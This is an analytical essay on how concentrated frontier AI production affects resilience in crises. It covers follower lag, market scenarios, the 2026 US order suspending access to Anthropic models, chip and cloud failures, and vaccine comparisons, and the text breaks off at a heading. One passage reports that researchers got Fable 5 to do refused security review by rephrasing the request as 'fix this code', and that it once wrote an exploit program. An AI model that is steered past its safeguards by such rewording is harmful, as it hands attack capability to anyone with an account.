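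Money and chips also favour the leaders. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A follower has to expand at that rate just to keep its share of the new supply. Woodward and Rogoyski describe material shortages of AI chips and the memory they need. The buyers who can pay most and sign the longest contracts will probably get them first. But Woodward and Rogoyski also write that most leading developers carry more debt relative to income than almost any other industry would tolerate. If lenders lost patience, the leaders might have to slow down.

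*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, from Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models closely, suggests that closed developers may also pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A developer that only publishes its model's weights doesn't see most of what people do with the model.

### What may narrow it

The sixfold estimate implies that a developer three months behind would have about 64% of the leader's budget. Moonshot almost certainly has much less, so something other than money must be keeping it close to the leader.

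Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offers part of an explanation. He writes that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A medium-sized country could buy 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so together they could do 10^26 in about 290 days.

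The estimate by Ho and colleagues supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. On their scale, the best models gained about 0.55 points a year, and better algorithms alone would have produced about 0.3 points of that gain.

This is less encouraging for followers than it first appears. Developers run many experiments before a final training run, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If algorithms matter more than budgets, a developer that keeps its algorithms secret may stay ahead without outspending anyone. Kaplan's statement makes it more likely that a follower could afford to train a frontier model, but no more likely that it would know how to train one.

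Followers can avoid some of the research by distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a better one. A developer can do this by sending many questions to a closed model, and so get some of the benefit of the leader's methods without learning what they are. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because these models also draw on the compute used to train another model. Distillation could explain why the public gap is so short. However, outsiders can't distil a model that its owner has not released. A follower that relies on distillation will therefore tend to catch up shortly after each release but rarely take the lead, and it could no longer distil the leader's models if the leader cut off access.

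Developers could also spread training over many sites. Normally the chips in a training run exchange results constantly, which requires very fast connections inside one data centre. Developers can instead let each site work alone for a while and then combine the results over ordinary long-distance links. Universities or smaller countries could then pool clusters that are too small on their own, without first finding the power supply for a giant one. But pooling does not add chips, which most countries lack, and the leaders can link their own sites in the same way.

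Over the next year or two, followers seem more likely to stay some months behind the leaders than to catch up or fall much further behind. Secrecy and automated research are the main reasons to expect a longer lag. Both are recent, and neither has clearly lengthened the gap between public models so far.

### Four possible markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sets out four scenarios for the future of the AI market, depending on how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one. The last column below gives the implications of each scenario for recovery from a crisis.

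| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Where a society could turn after a shock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Many suppliers, or a model of its own |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Any of a few very large suppliers |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general work | Low | Whoever leads in the relevant field, possibly a local company |
| Big AI | No | High | The one or two companies whose model is good enough |

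The view that concentration is temporary assumes that one of two of Gahntz's four scenarios, Generic AI or Specialized Frontiers, will come about. But Gahntz expects the companies that supply chips and computing to do well in all four. A country could have twenty models to choose from and still depend on one factory in Taiwan for the chips to run them.

Evidence about prices and customer behavior would help tell the scenarios apart. If the cost of a competitive model fell to an amount a mid-sized company could borrow, Big AI and Brent Crude AI would look much less likely. If users kept paying several times more for the newest closed model when a free one was only a few months behind, models would not be interchangeable in practice. Measuring how far open models lag on private benchmarks would show whether they only look equivalent on familiar tests.

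The evidence on whether models are interchangeable is mixed. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI, reported in August 2026 that open models can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as closed ones. Interconnects observes that the best closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks", which leaves open models permanently catching up. Both can be right, since the market for last year's tasks may already resemble Generic AI while the market for this year's hardest tasks is still Big AI.

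### When an older model is good enough

Much of the work after a disaster only has to meet a fixed standard. This includes translating instructions, sorting thousands of damage reports, planning routes for repair crews and installing fixes for known software flaws. Once a model does these things well, a better one adds little. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling, citing programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Mozilla's comparison suggests that the ceiling for everyday work is already within reach, because either kind of model can do tasks that take a person less than eight hours.

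Users also need hardware that can run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even when stored at half a byte each. That is more than 17 H100 chips can hold in memory. A regional government might have enough hardware, but a field hospital will not. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. The hospital's lag is therefore probably closer to a year than to three months.

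An older model is a much poorer substitute when the goal is to beat an opponent. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a small advantage can matter a great deal in such contests. Defenders trying to get an intruder out of a power company's network may need a model at least as good as the intruder's. That does not always require a frontier model, since most attackers do not have one either. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 worked backwards from published security fixes to build attacks on six versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A defender with the same model could check for the same weaknesses, but would still have to get the fix to users before an attacker struck.

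Research into an unfamiliar problem is the hardest case to judge. A cheap model can partly make up for being weaker by making more attempts. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one attempt with Claude costs as much as 71 with DeepSeek. If each DeepSeek attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of the 71 would succeed 97% of the time. Extra attempts help only if the chance of success is above zero and somebody can recognise a success. Kimi K3 failed all 41 browser tasks, which suggests that the chance may be close to zero for some problems.

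How long a society can wait matters too. A country that will spend ten years rebuilding its grid loses little if it gets a capability four months late. A hospital whose systems are down, or a city in the first weeks of an epidemic, can't wait that long and has to make do with whatever model it can already run.

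## Whether access can be withdrawn in an emergency

A society that depends on somebody else's model can also lose access after it has started using it. Between April and December 2026, Anthropic and the US government decided several times who could use some of the most capable models. None of these decisions came during a disaster, but they give some idea of what a country in a crisis could expect.

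### Selected defenders first

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, an approach called staged access, in which everyone else gets a new model later or never. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage.

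The launch partners were all American, and European authorities knew little about the model. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The German agency had not tested the model, but Britain's AI Security Institute had. The Decoder says this was because the British institute had over 100 technical staff and a record of testing models before release, while the EU's AI Office had struggled to hire. A dependent state may therefore be able to earn early access if it has something to offer the developer. The institute's access did not help the rest of Britain much, because British banks still could not use Mythos in mid-July, according to Seers's *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*.

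Large American banks received Anthropic's Mythos model first. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said all relevant institutions should have it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). On the same day, Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) suggested that the wait would be short. But when euro-area finance ministers discussed the matter on May 4, none of their governments had access. The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* also reports a dissent from the Swiss regulator FINMA, which warned that immediate, broad access could itself endanger banks because the model's findings might overwhelm the teams handling them.

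The US government was one reason for the delay. Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos, for a total of 120, but the White House opposed this, worried about misuse and capacity. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reported that officials believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Meanwhile, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and codes, was already using Mythos, and the US Treasury had asked for access.

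On June 2 Anthropic expanded the programme after several weeks of work with its partners and the government. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members from more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health systems. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If the number is 200,000, Glasswing's roughly 200 members were one in a thousand. The programme protected many more people than this share suggests, because when one member fixes a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the update gets the fix. But it did little for organizations running their own old or unusual systems.

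The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, agreed access with Anthropic in June and began testing in September, five months after the April announcement. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of releasing it, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The open-weight GLM-5.3 also took about five months to acquire some of the same hacking ability, so European defenders who waited that long got little or no head start over attackers.

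### The order of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a letter from the US Department of Commerce on June 12 ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

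Some users kept a good substitute. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the networking company Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos still had the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA was cut off. Anthropic's other models kept running for everybody. Most customers therefore had to use the next best model instead of the best, which is a much smaller loss than having no model at all.

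The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's filters. According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems but did the work when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". In one case it also wrote a program showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and had turned to export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic disputes this and says it got a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details.

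The government's worry was reasonable on its face. Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5 with a set of filters added, so a general method of bypassing the filters would have given anyone with an account a tool that finds flaws better than nearly all human experts. The warning came from a company that had invested in Anthropic but also competes with it. If officials had waited two weeks for thorough tests and the method had turned out to be general, attackers could have used it during those two weeks.

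Later tests did not support the alarm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit program. This is the company's evidence about its own product, but Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert who read the research at Anthropic's request, concluded that the controls harmed US cybersecurity. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, which is odd if those abilities were the reason for the order. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a "supply chain risk", and some observers suspected that the order was a punishment. Outsiders cannot tell how much that dispute contributed.

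On June 26 the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, from the controls on Mythos 5 but not on Fable 5. A group of American organizations that run critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the order. Foreign Glasswing partners still had to wait for Mythos 5.

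Anthropic made concessions to get its models back online. It added a filter that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, along with staff and compute for testing them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

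In the same week, the administration asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the administration had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and described the arrangement as short-term. This kind of restriction is much less visible than a shutdown because no customer loses anything they already had.

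### What was new in the law

American export law covers technology as well as goods. It also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation, and had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an analysis for Lawfare, found the legal basis plausible but thought it depended on what exactly the government wanted to control:

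- **The model's parameters** fit the law best. But customers never receive this file, so a control on it would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including researchers who might be needed to fix the problem.
- **Dangerous outputs**, such as instructions for a cyberattack, arguably count as controlled technology too. Banning all foreign use on this ground makes sense only if the filters don't work.
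- **Any use of the running model** is the hardest to justify, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet.

Rozenshtein wrote before the letter's legal grounds were public. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule covering items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, or access to one as an export. Three of its own advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, had suggested that remote access was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access. Commerce had also never used the military intelligence rule to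 require licences for every foreigner in the world.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, so a court may never rule on them. Even a strong legal case is of limited use to a hospital or foreign ministry that needs the model within days.

### What customers and allies said

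Woodward and Rogoyski report that companies that had built the models into their daily work had to stop in the middle of tasks. More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the administration that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. The direct damage seems to have been modest, as one would expect for models that had been out for three days.

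Allied politicians cared more about the precedent. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, gave a similar warning about nations that depend on others for technology. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that only a week before the US government made Anthropic cut off its allies' access, a US presidential memorandum had told national security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system they rely on.

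On July 7, the European Central Bank told large banks to prepare for attacks that use models like Mythos and to submit their plans by October 31, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*. Many of those banks had never been able to try such a model, and the question of access was still unsettled.

### Chokepoints and the example of GPS

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in 2019, in *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argued that a state that controls a hub in a global network can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Their examples were the messaging system that banks use for international payments and the infrastructure of the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the idea to frontier AI, where the hub is a handful of products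 and the data centres that run them.

The panopticon effect, in which a provider learns about its users from the data they send, could matter as much after a shock as the chokepoint effect, in which the provider cuts them off. A country that uses a closed model to repair its power grid has to send the developer details of what is broken. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to get past the model's filters. This is a sensible safety measure, but it leaves a company under another government's jurisdiction holding a month of records about the country's weak points. A government might avoid the model for this reason even if nobody threatened to cut off its access.

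Satellite navigation shows how states respond when they depend on a service that another state can withdraw. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe responded by building Galileo and China by building BeiDou, while Russia restored its own system, GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the possibility of denial was enough to make even close allies pay for a duplicate, because no assurance from Washington could be fully credible.

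The precedent is a better guide to what dependent states will want than to what they can get. Galileo did not begin its first services until 2016, but the delay was tolerable because a navigation signal that was good enough in 2000 is still useful. A country that took sixteen years to match a current frontier model would end up with something almost worthless. GPS also serves each additional user at almost no extra cost, whereas every answer from an AI model uses compute that someone else could have used.

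### China's models and who could restrict them

Many countries see Chinese open-weight models as insurance against American restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China also has export controls and could restrict its companies' future models, for instance if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) describes the American and Chinese governments as tightening control over frontier models.

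When the US government restricts a closed model, users lose it the same day. If China banned new open-weight releases, by contrast, everyone who had downloaded earlier models could keep running them, though they would fall further behind as newer ones came out. The United States learned in the 1990s how hard it is to control something people can copy. It classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of the restrictions. A dependent state with a downloaded Chinese model and its own chips is therefore fairly safe from a sudden cut-off.

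### The dispute over encryption

In July 2026 Anthropic published two results that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result threatened any system in use.

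By December the government was much less relaxed about such research. The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites the Financial Times as saying that unpublished discoveries, rather than the papers from July, were the cause. In a joint statement on December 5, the two companies said that they had told the government about weaknesses that posed no immediate threat to the public, had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against misuse. They did not announce a pause. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". By December 8 the NSA was disputing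 the reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

Whatever the NSA asked for, nobody has lost access to a model because of it, but outsiders lack information. If a common form of encryption is weaker than people think, a bank in Brazil needs to know which systems to replace first, and replacing them can take years. Publishing the details could help attackers long before the bank had finished. Keeping them within two companies and one government is defensible for a while, but it lets that government decide when other countries learn that they are exposed, and the government has an obvious interest in reading those countries' messages.

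### Whether a cut-off would last through a disaster

The June order lasted under three weeks, and most such orders will probably be short too. AI companies earn money by selling access, so they want it restored quickly. Rozenshtein notes that the government also wanted a quick settlement, since a long ban could reduce confidence in the whole American AI industry. Each cut-off gives foreign customers another reason to switch to a rival or to a Chinese model they can download.

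Cut-offs would be a small problem if they came at random. If the US government issued one 19-day order every year, a country whose worst emergency lasted 30 days would have about a 13% chance of some overlap ((19 + 30) / 365). On average, it would lose the model for 5% of the emergency, which is less downtime than many organizations tolerate from their own computer systems.

But a cut-off is probably more likely during a large cyberattack than at other times. The government acted in June because it feared that criminals or hostile states could use the model for cyberattacks, and that fear would be greatest while a large attack was under way. Officials might then withdraw a model in good faith to stop the attackers, and take it away from the victims too. Nineteen days would be a long time for victims to go without it during an attack.

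Commercial pressure also protects some countries less than others. It worked quickly in June partly because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, so American companies lost the models too and complained. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, the next order could affect only foreigners. It could even single out one small country whose business no large AI company would miss much. None of the 2026 restrictions did this. An American government would have little reason to do it to a friendly state after an earthquake, but it might do so in a war or a trade dispute.

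A producer state in crisis may be able to limit foreign access without forbidding it. In spring 2026 the White House was worried about how much compute Anthropic had, while American agencies wanted more use of the model. If a shock damaged data centres or sharply raised demand, the government could ask for its own agencies and hospitals to be served first, as many governments did with vaccines during the pandemic. Foreign customers would still have valid contracts but might face long delays.

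## What happens when concentrated production fails

A government that has cut off access to a model can restore it the same day, but if a war or an accident destroys the factory or data centre behind the model, customers have to wait until somebody rebuilds it.

### A year without Taiwanese chips

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of world GDP, more than the pandemic or the 2007–09 financial crisis (republished in Insurance Journal, February 2026). A Chinese air and sea blockade without a war would cost 5.3% of world GDP, mostly because of lost chip supplies. The economists assume that industries which use chips would cut output in line with the drop in supply, since one missing part can stop a production line.

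Vision of Humanity, a peace research website, puts the cost of a blockade at only 2.8% of world output. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) gives figures close to the higher estimates, but they also come from Bloomberg. Much depends on how long the conflict lasts. Bloomberg thinks a war could plausibly last a few months and a blockade would end well within a year, but for simplicity it models both as lasting a full year. However, its estimate for the US economy leaves out a Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals, and it may understate how far AI shares would fall.

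The effects could outlast the conflict. Stocks of chips would run out within weeks, and exports could take months to restart if a blockade had idled the factories. If a war destroyed the factories, the world would need other suppliers, and Chatham House expects building them to take decades. Taiwan also depends on imported energy, so the factories could stop without being damaged. Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, warned that an interruption to the energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economics ministry dismissed the concern, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026).

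AI is more exposed than most industries. Bloomberg assumes that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's cutting-edge logic chips, while the US Treasury Secretary puts Taiwan's share of high-end chips at 97%, according to SETN's *美財長再點名台灣！直言97%高階晶片在台是弱點 喊話產能回流美國* (2026). The two figures presumably rest on different definitions of an advanced chip. The higher one better reflects AI's exposure, since TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

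Existing data centres would keep running, however, so people could keep using the models they had. The main loss would be growth. New supply of AI compute has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total grows at the same rate and new supply stops for a year, the world ends that year with 40% (1/2.5) of the compute it would otherwise have had. After two years it has 16%. Factories outside Taiwan would make the shortfall somewhat smaller. But chips are already scarce, so there would be little spare supply, and a country that wanted more AI for its recovery would have to outbid current users. According to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has told investors that the shortage in AI is of chips rather than power.

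A disaster at ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, would probably take longer to have an effect than one in Taiwan, because chipmakers already own the machines they use. They would first run short of new machines for factories under construction, and later of spare parts for existing machines. But the disaster would also affect every advanced chipmaker outside Taiwan, including those that would otherwise try to replace Taiwan's output.

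### Failures in the cloud

Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) group their data centres into regions, and a fault in one region can affect customers around the world. On the night of October 19, 2025, a software error disrupted many AWS services in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the error to an automated program that updates the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. Several copies of the program run at once as a precaution. One copy was unusually slow and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set because it was out of date. This left the database with no address, so new connections could not find it, and the program could not repair the record.

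Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes. That fixed the original fault, but the outage lasted about 14 and a half hours in total. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, and it tried to reconnect to so many at once that the attempts timed out. AWS had no established procedure for this. Once engineers had solved that problem, a backlog of network updates caused further failures.

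Customers outside Virginia had trouble too. Some could not sign in, and the messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Servers that were already running continued to work, and customers with a second copy of their database in another region could still use that copy.

Most emergency services could manage for 14 hours without an AI model, but physical damage takes much longer to repair. In early March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles hit three AWS data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The strikes disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region (Kahn 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). They were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres.

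AWS builds each region from several separate zones that back one another up. Iranian strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so the standard recovery plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Six months later, the Bahrain region was still offline, and Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that customers in both countries had permanently lost data. Most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

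An AI developer can protect a model's parameters in the same way, by keeping copies on several continents. Replacing the hardware would be much harder. A bank that has to leave Bahrain needs some ordinary servers, which other regions can usually provide, but a developer that loses one of the largest AI sites needs hundreds of thousands of scarce chips.

Military use also makes data centres more likely targets. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks, and Iran's Fars News Agency said the data centre in Bahrain was hit because it supported the enemy's military. It is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any military systems. If armed forces, banks and hospitals all rely on the same few sites, an enemy has a strong reason to attack them. It may not need to hit the servers, because destroying some of the cooling equipment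 can take a data centre offline.

### Covid vaccines from a few producers

The Covid pandemic is probably the closest past case of a few producers solving a global crisis. The companies with the best vaccines kept operating, and the rest of the world needed what they made. The first vaccines were approved within 11 months of the publication of the virus's genome, according to *The quest for more effective vaccine markets*. Developing a vaccine takes ten years on average and had never taken less than four. Developers in China and Russia released their own vaccines at almost the same time as the multinationals, and regulators had approved 35 vaccines by March 2022. So although few countries led the work, many teams tried different approaches.

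Vaccine distribution went much less well. In the first year, high-income countries vaccinated 75–80% of their people and low-income countries less than 10%, according to *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*. COVAX, an international programme to supply vaccines fairly, got nearly three-quarters of its initial doses from one Indian supplier. When a large wave of infections reached India in March 2021, the country banned vaccine exports, which left COVAX 90 million doses short. By the end of 2022, only about 22% of people in low-income countries had received at least one dose, according to *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world*.

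Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, estimated what wider sharing would have achieved. They simulated the epidemic in 152 countries, with separate age groups in each, and fitted the model to estimates of actual infections and deaths. The world had the same total number of doses in each of five scenarios:

- Countries use the doses they really used.
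- Countries start sharing once they have offered two doses to everyone eligible.
- They start once they have vaccinated people aged 40 and over.
- They start once they have vaccinated people aged 65 and over.
- The world pools all doses from the start of 2021 and divides them by the number of unvaccinated people in each country.

The countries affect one another because more infections worldwide bring more contagious variants sooner.

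In the model, full sharing of vaccine doses prevents 295.8 million infections and 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. Deaths fall by 13% worldwide and by 39% in low-income countries, but rise by 22% in high-income countries if those countries lift restrictions when they actually did. If high-income countries keep restrictions longer to make up for the doses they give away, deaths worldwide fall by 37%, from 133 to 84 per 100,000 people.

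Late sharing achieves much less. Few countries had vaccinated everyone over 40 before the middle of 2021, and by then many poorer countries had already gone through large waves of infection.

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* looked at a more modest goal, COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of people in the countries it supported. Missing this target led to an estimated 156,900 additional deaths, but vaccination prevented about 7.4 million deaths in the same group of countries. The two models are not directly comparable, but they suggest that having vaccines early saved more lives in poorer countries than fair distribution would have saved in addition. This is a point in favour of a few strong producers, as long as they share some of what they produce.

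We can't tell from either result how many doses a different system would have made. Moore and colleagues note that the countries that financed and produced the vaccines already had plenty, so they had little incentive to increase production. More producers in poorer countries might have increased the total. Sharing would help less, though, if health services could not deliver the extra doses or people refused them.

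### Doses, parameters and chips

Some parts of an AI system are as hard to share as vaccines, and others are much easier.

| | Vaccine dose | Model parameters | AI chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the recipient copy it? | No | Yes, almost free of charge | No |
| Does using it exhaust it? | Yes | No | No, but it can do only so much work at once |
| What limits supply in a crisis? | Factories and delivery | The owner's permission | Factories, then electricity |

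The comparison with vaccines works best for chips. In an AI shortage, a country without data centres would be in much the same position as a country without vaccine factories was in 2021. Chips are somewhat easier to share than vaccine doses, because a data centre that serves offices in Ohio during the day could serve hospitals in Kenya when it is night in Ohio.

The comparison with vaccine production is weakest for model parameters. If a developer published the parameters of its best model during a crisis, every country with suitable hardware could be running it within days. Vaccine makers could not have done anything similar, even by publishing their recipes, because companies expanded production through licences, contracts and help with unfamiliar manufacturing methods.

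People can copy what an AI finds. If a laboratory in Boston uses a frontier model to design a vaccine, a factory in Senegal can make it without using the model. Unequal access to AI therefore does less harm when one solution works everywhere than when each place needs its own, as when engineers have to repair hundreds of different water systems.

Another difference favours restriction. A model's parameters can help an attacker, whereas a vaccine dose given to a foreign country cannot be used against the donor and may protect it by slowing the spread of new variants. Moore and colleagues conclude that vaccine sharing benefits every country in the long run, but that does not mean sharing AI would.

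### After a global catastrophe

Most of the world's farms and power stations would keep working through a pandemic or a war over Taiwan, but they might not after a large nuclear war. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill think survivors would probably rebuild even if most people died. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, and survivors would start with books, machines and domesticated crops, which the first farmers lacked.

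The disagreement is mostly about resources and time. Ord expects scrap metal and abandoned mines to make materials easier to get than they were in the eighteenth century, while MacAskill worries that people have already burned much of the most accessible coal. The industrial revolution started only once, so it is hard to tell how much it depended on luck. If rebuilding took longer than a lifetime, everyone who had run the old systems would die before it was finished.

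A slow recovery can still succeed. If natural disasters have a one-in-100,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year, a 3,000-year recovery would carry about a 3% risk of extinction from them. The bigger danger may come afterwards, because a society that regained modern technology would also regain modern weapons and could collapse again with fewer resources left.

New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson looked for island countries that could get through a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail. A very large volcanic eruption could have a similar effect. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu seemed the most resilient, mainly because they could still feed themselves. But New Zealand relies on trade, has weak points in its energy supply and cannot make many essential components, so its society could break down even with enough food.

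None of these five countries produces frontier AI, and even Australia, by far the largest of them, had no major publicly known AI data centre in operation in 2026. In a nuclear war between the United States and China, most large AI data centres would be in the countries under attack. An island could use any that survived only if the undersea cables still worked, the sites had power and the operators were willing to help. The places most likely to keep functioning would therefore probably have only the AI on their own machines. This is an inference from separate research on refuges and on compute, and much depends on who fights the war.

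### How long stored AI would last

Surviving chips would wear out, and for years or decades nobody might be able to make new ones. There seems to be no research on how long AI hardware would last in those conditions, so the figures here are illustrative. An island with 100 Nvidia H100 chips could run Kimi K3, the open-weight model that needs 18 of them for its parameters alone, for about 16 years if 10% of the remaining chips failed each year. It could run the model for about 7 years if 20% failed each year, and about 33 if 5% did.

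Power supplies, fans and storage drives might fail before the chips do. Technicians could take spares from broken machines, and they could probably make the chips last longer by using them less. A small model would be more dependable than Kimi K3, since it could run on any single working machine.

Judging by these numbers, stored AI could help during the first years of a recovery but not throughout one that takes centuries. Survivors might therefore do best to use the models early, while people with relevant experience are still alive to check the answers, and to print the most useful ones.

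An ordinary laptop running an AI model could be a useful store of practical knowledge. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, so it fits in the memory of many laptops. A solar panel can supply the electricity. Someone trying to repair a pump could describe the parts they have and get instructions in their own language, whereas a printed manual may cover a different pump, and the reader may not know which chapter they need.

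The model could also invent a step or get a number wrong, and people without the internet or an expert would struggle to notice. They will soon find out if advice about a pump is bad, but bad advice about a drug dose could kill someone first. Books contain mistakes too, but several people can check a book before the crisis, and it needs no electricity. Storing both would make sense, since a large library of text fits on the same drive as the model. Researchers could test the idea cheaply by giving some volunteers a local model and others a shelf of manuals, then asking both groups to purify water or fix a generator.

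All of this depends on someone having already released the model's parameters. A closed model could disappear along with its developer, even if a million people had used it every day.

### Losing the skills that AI replaces

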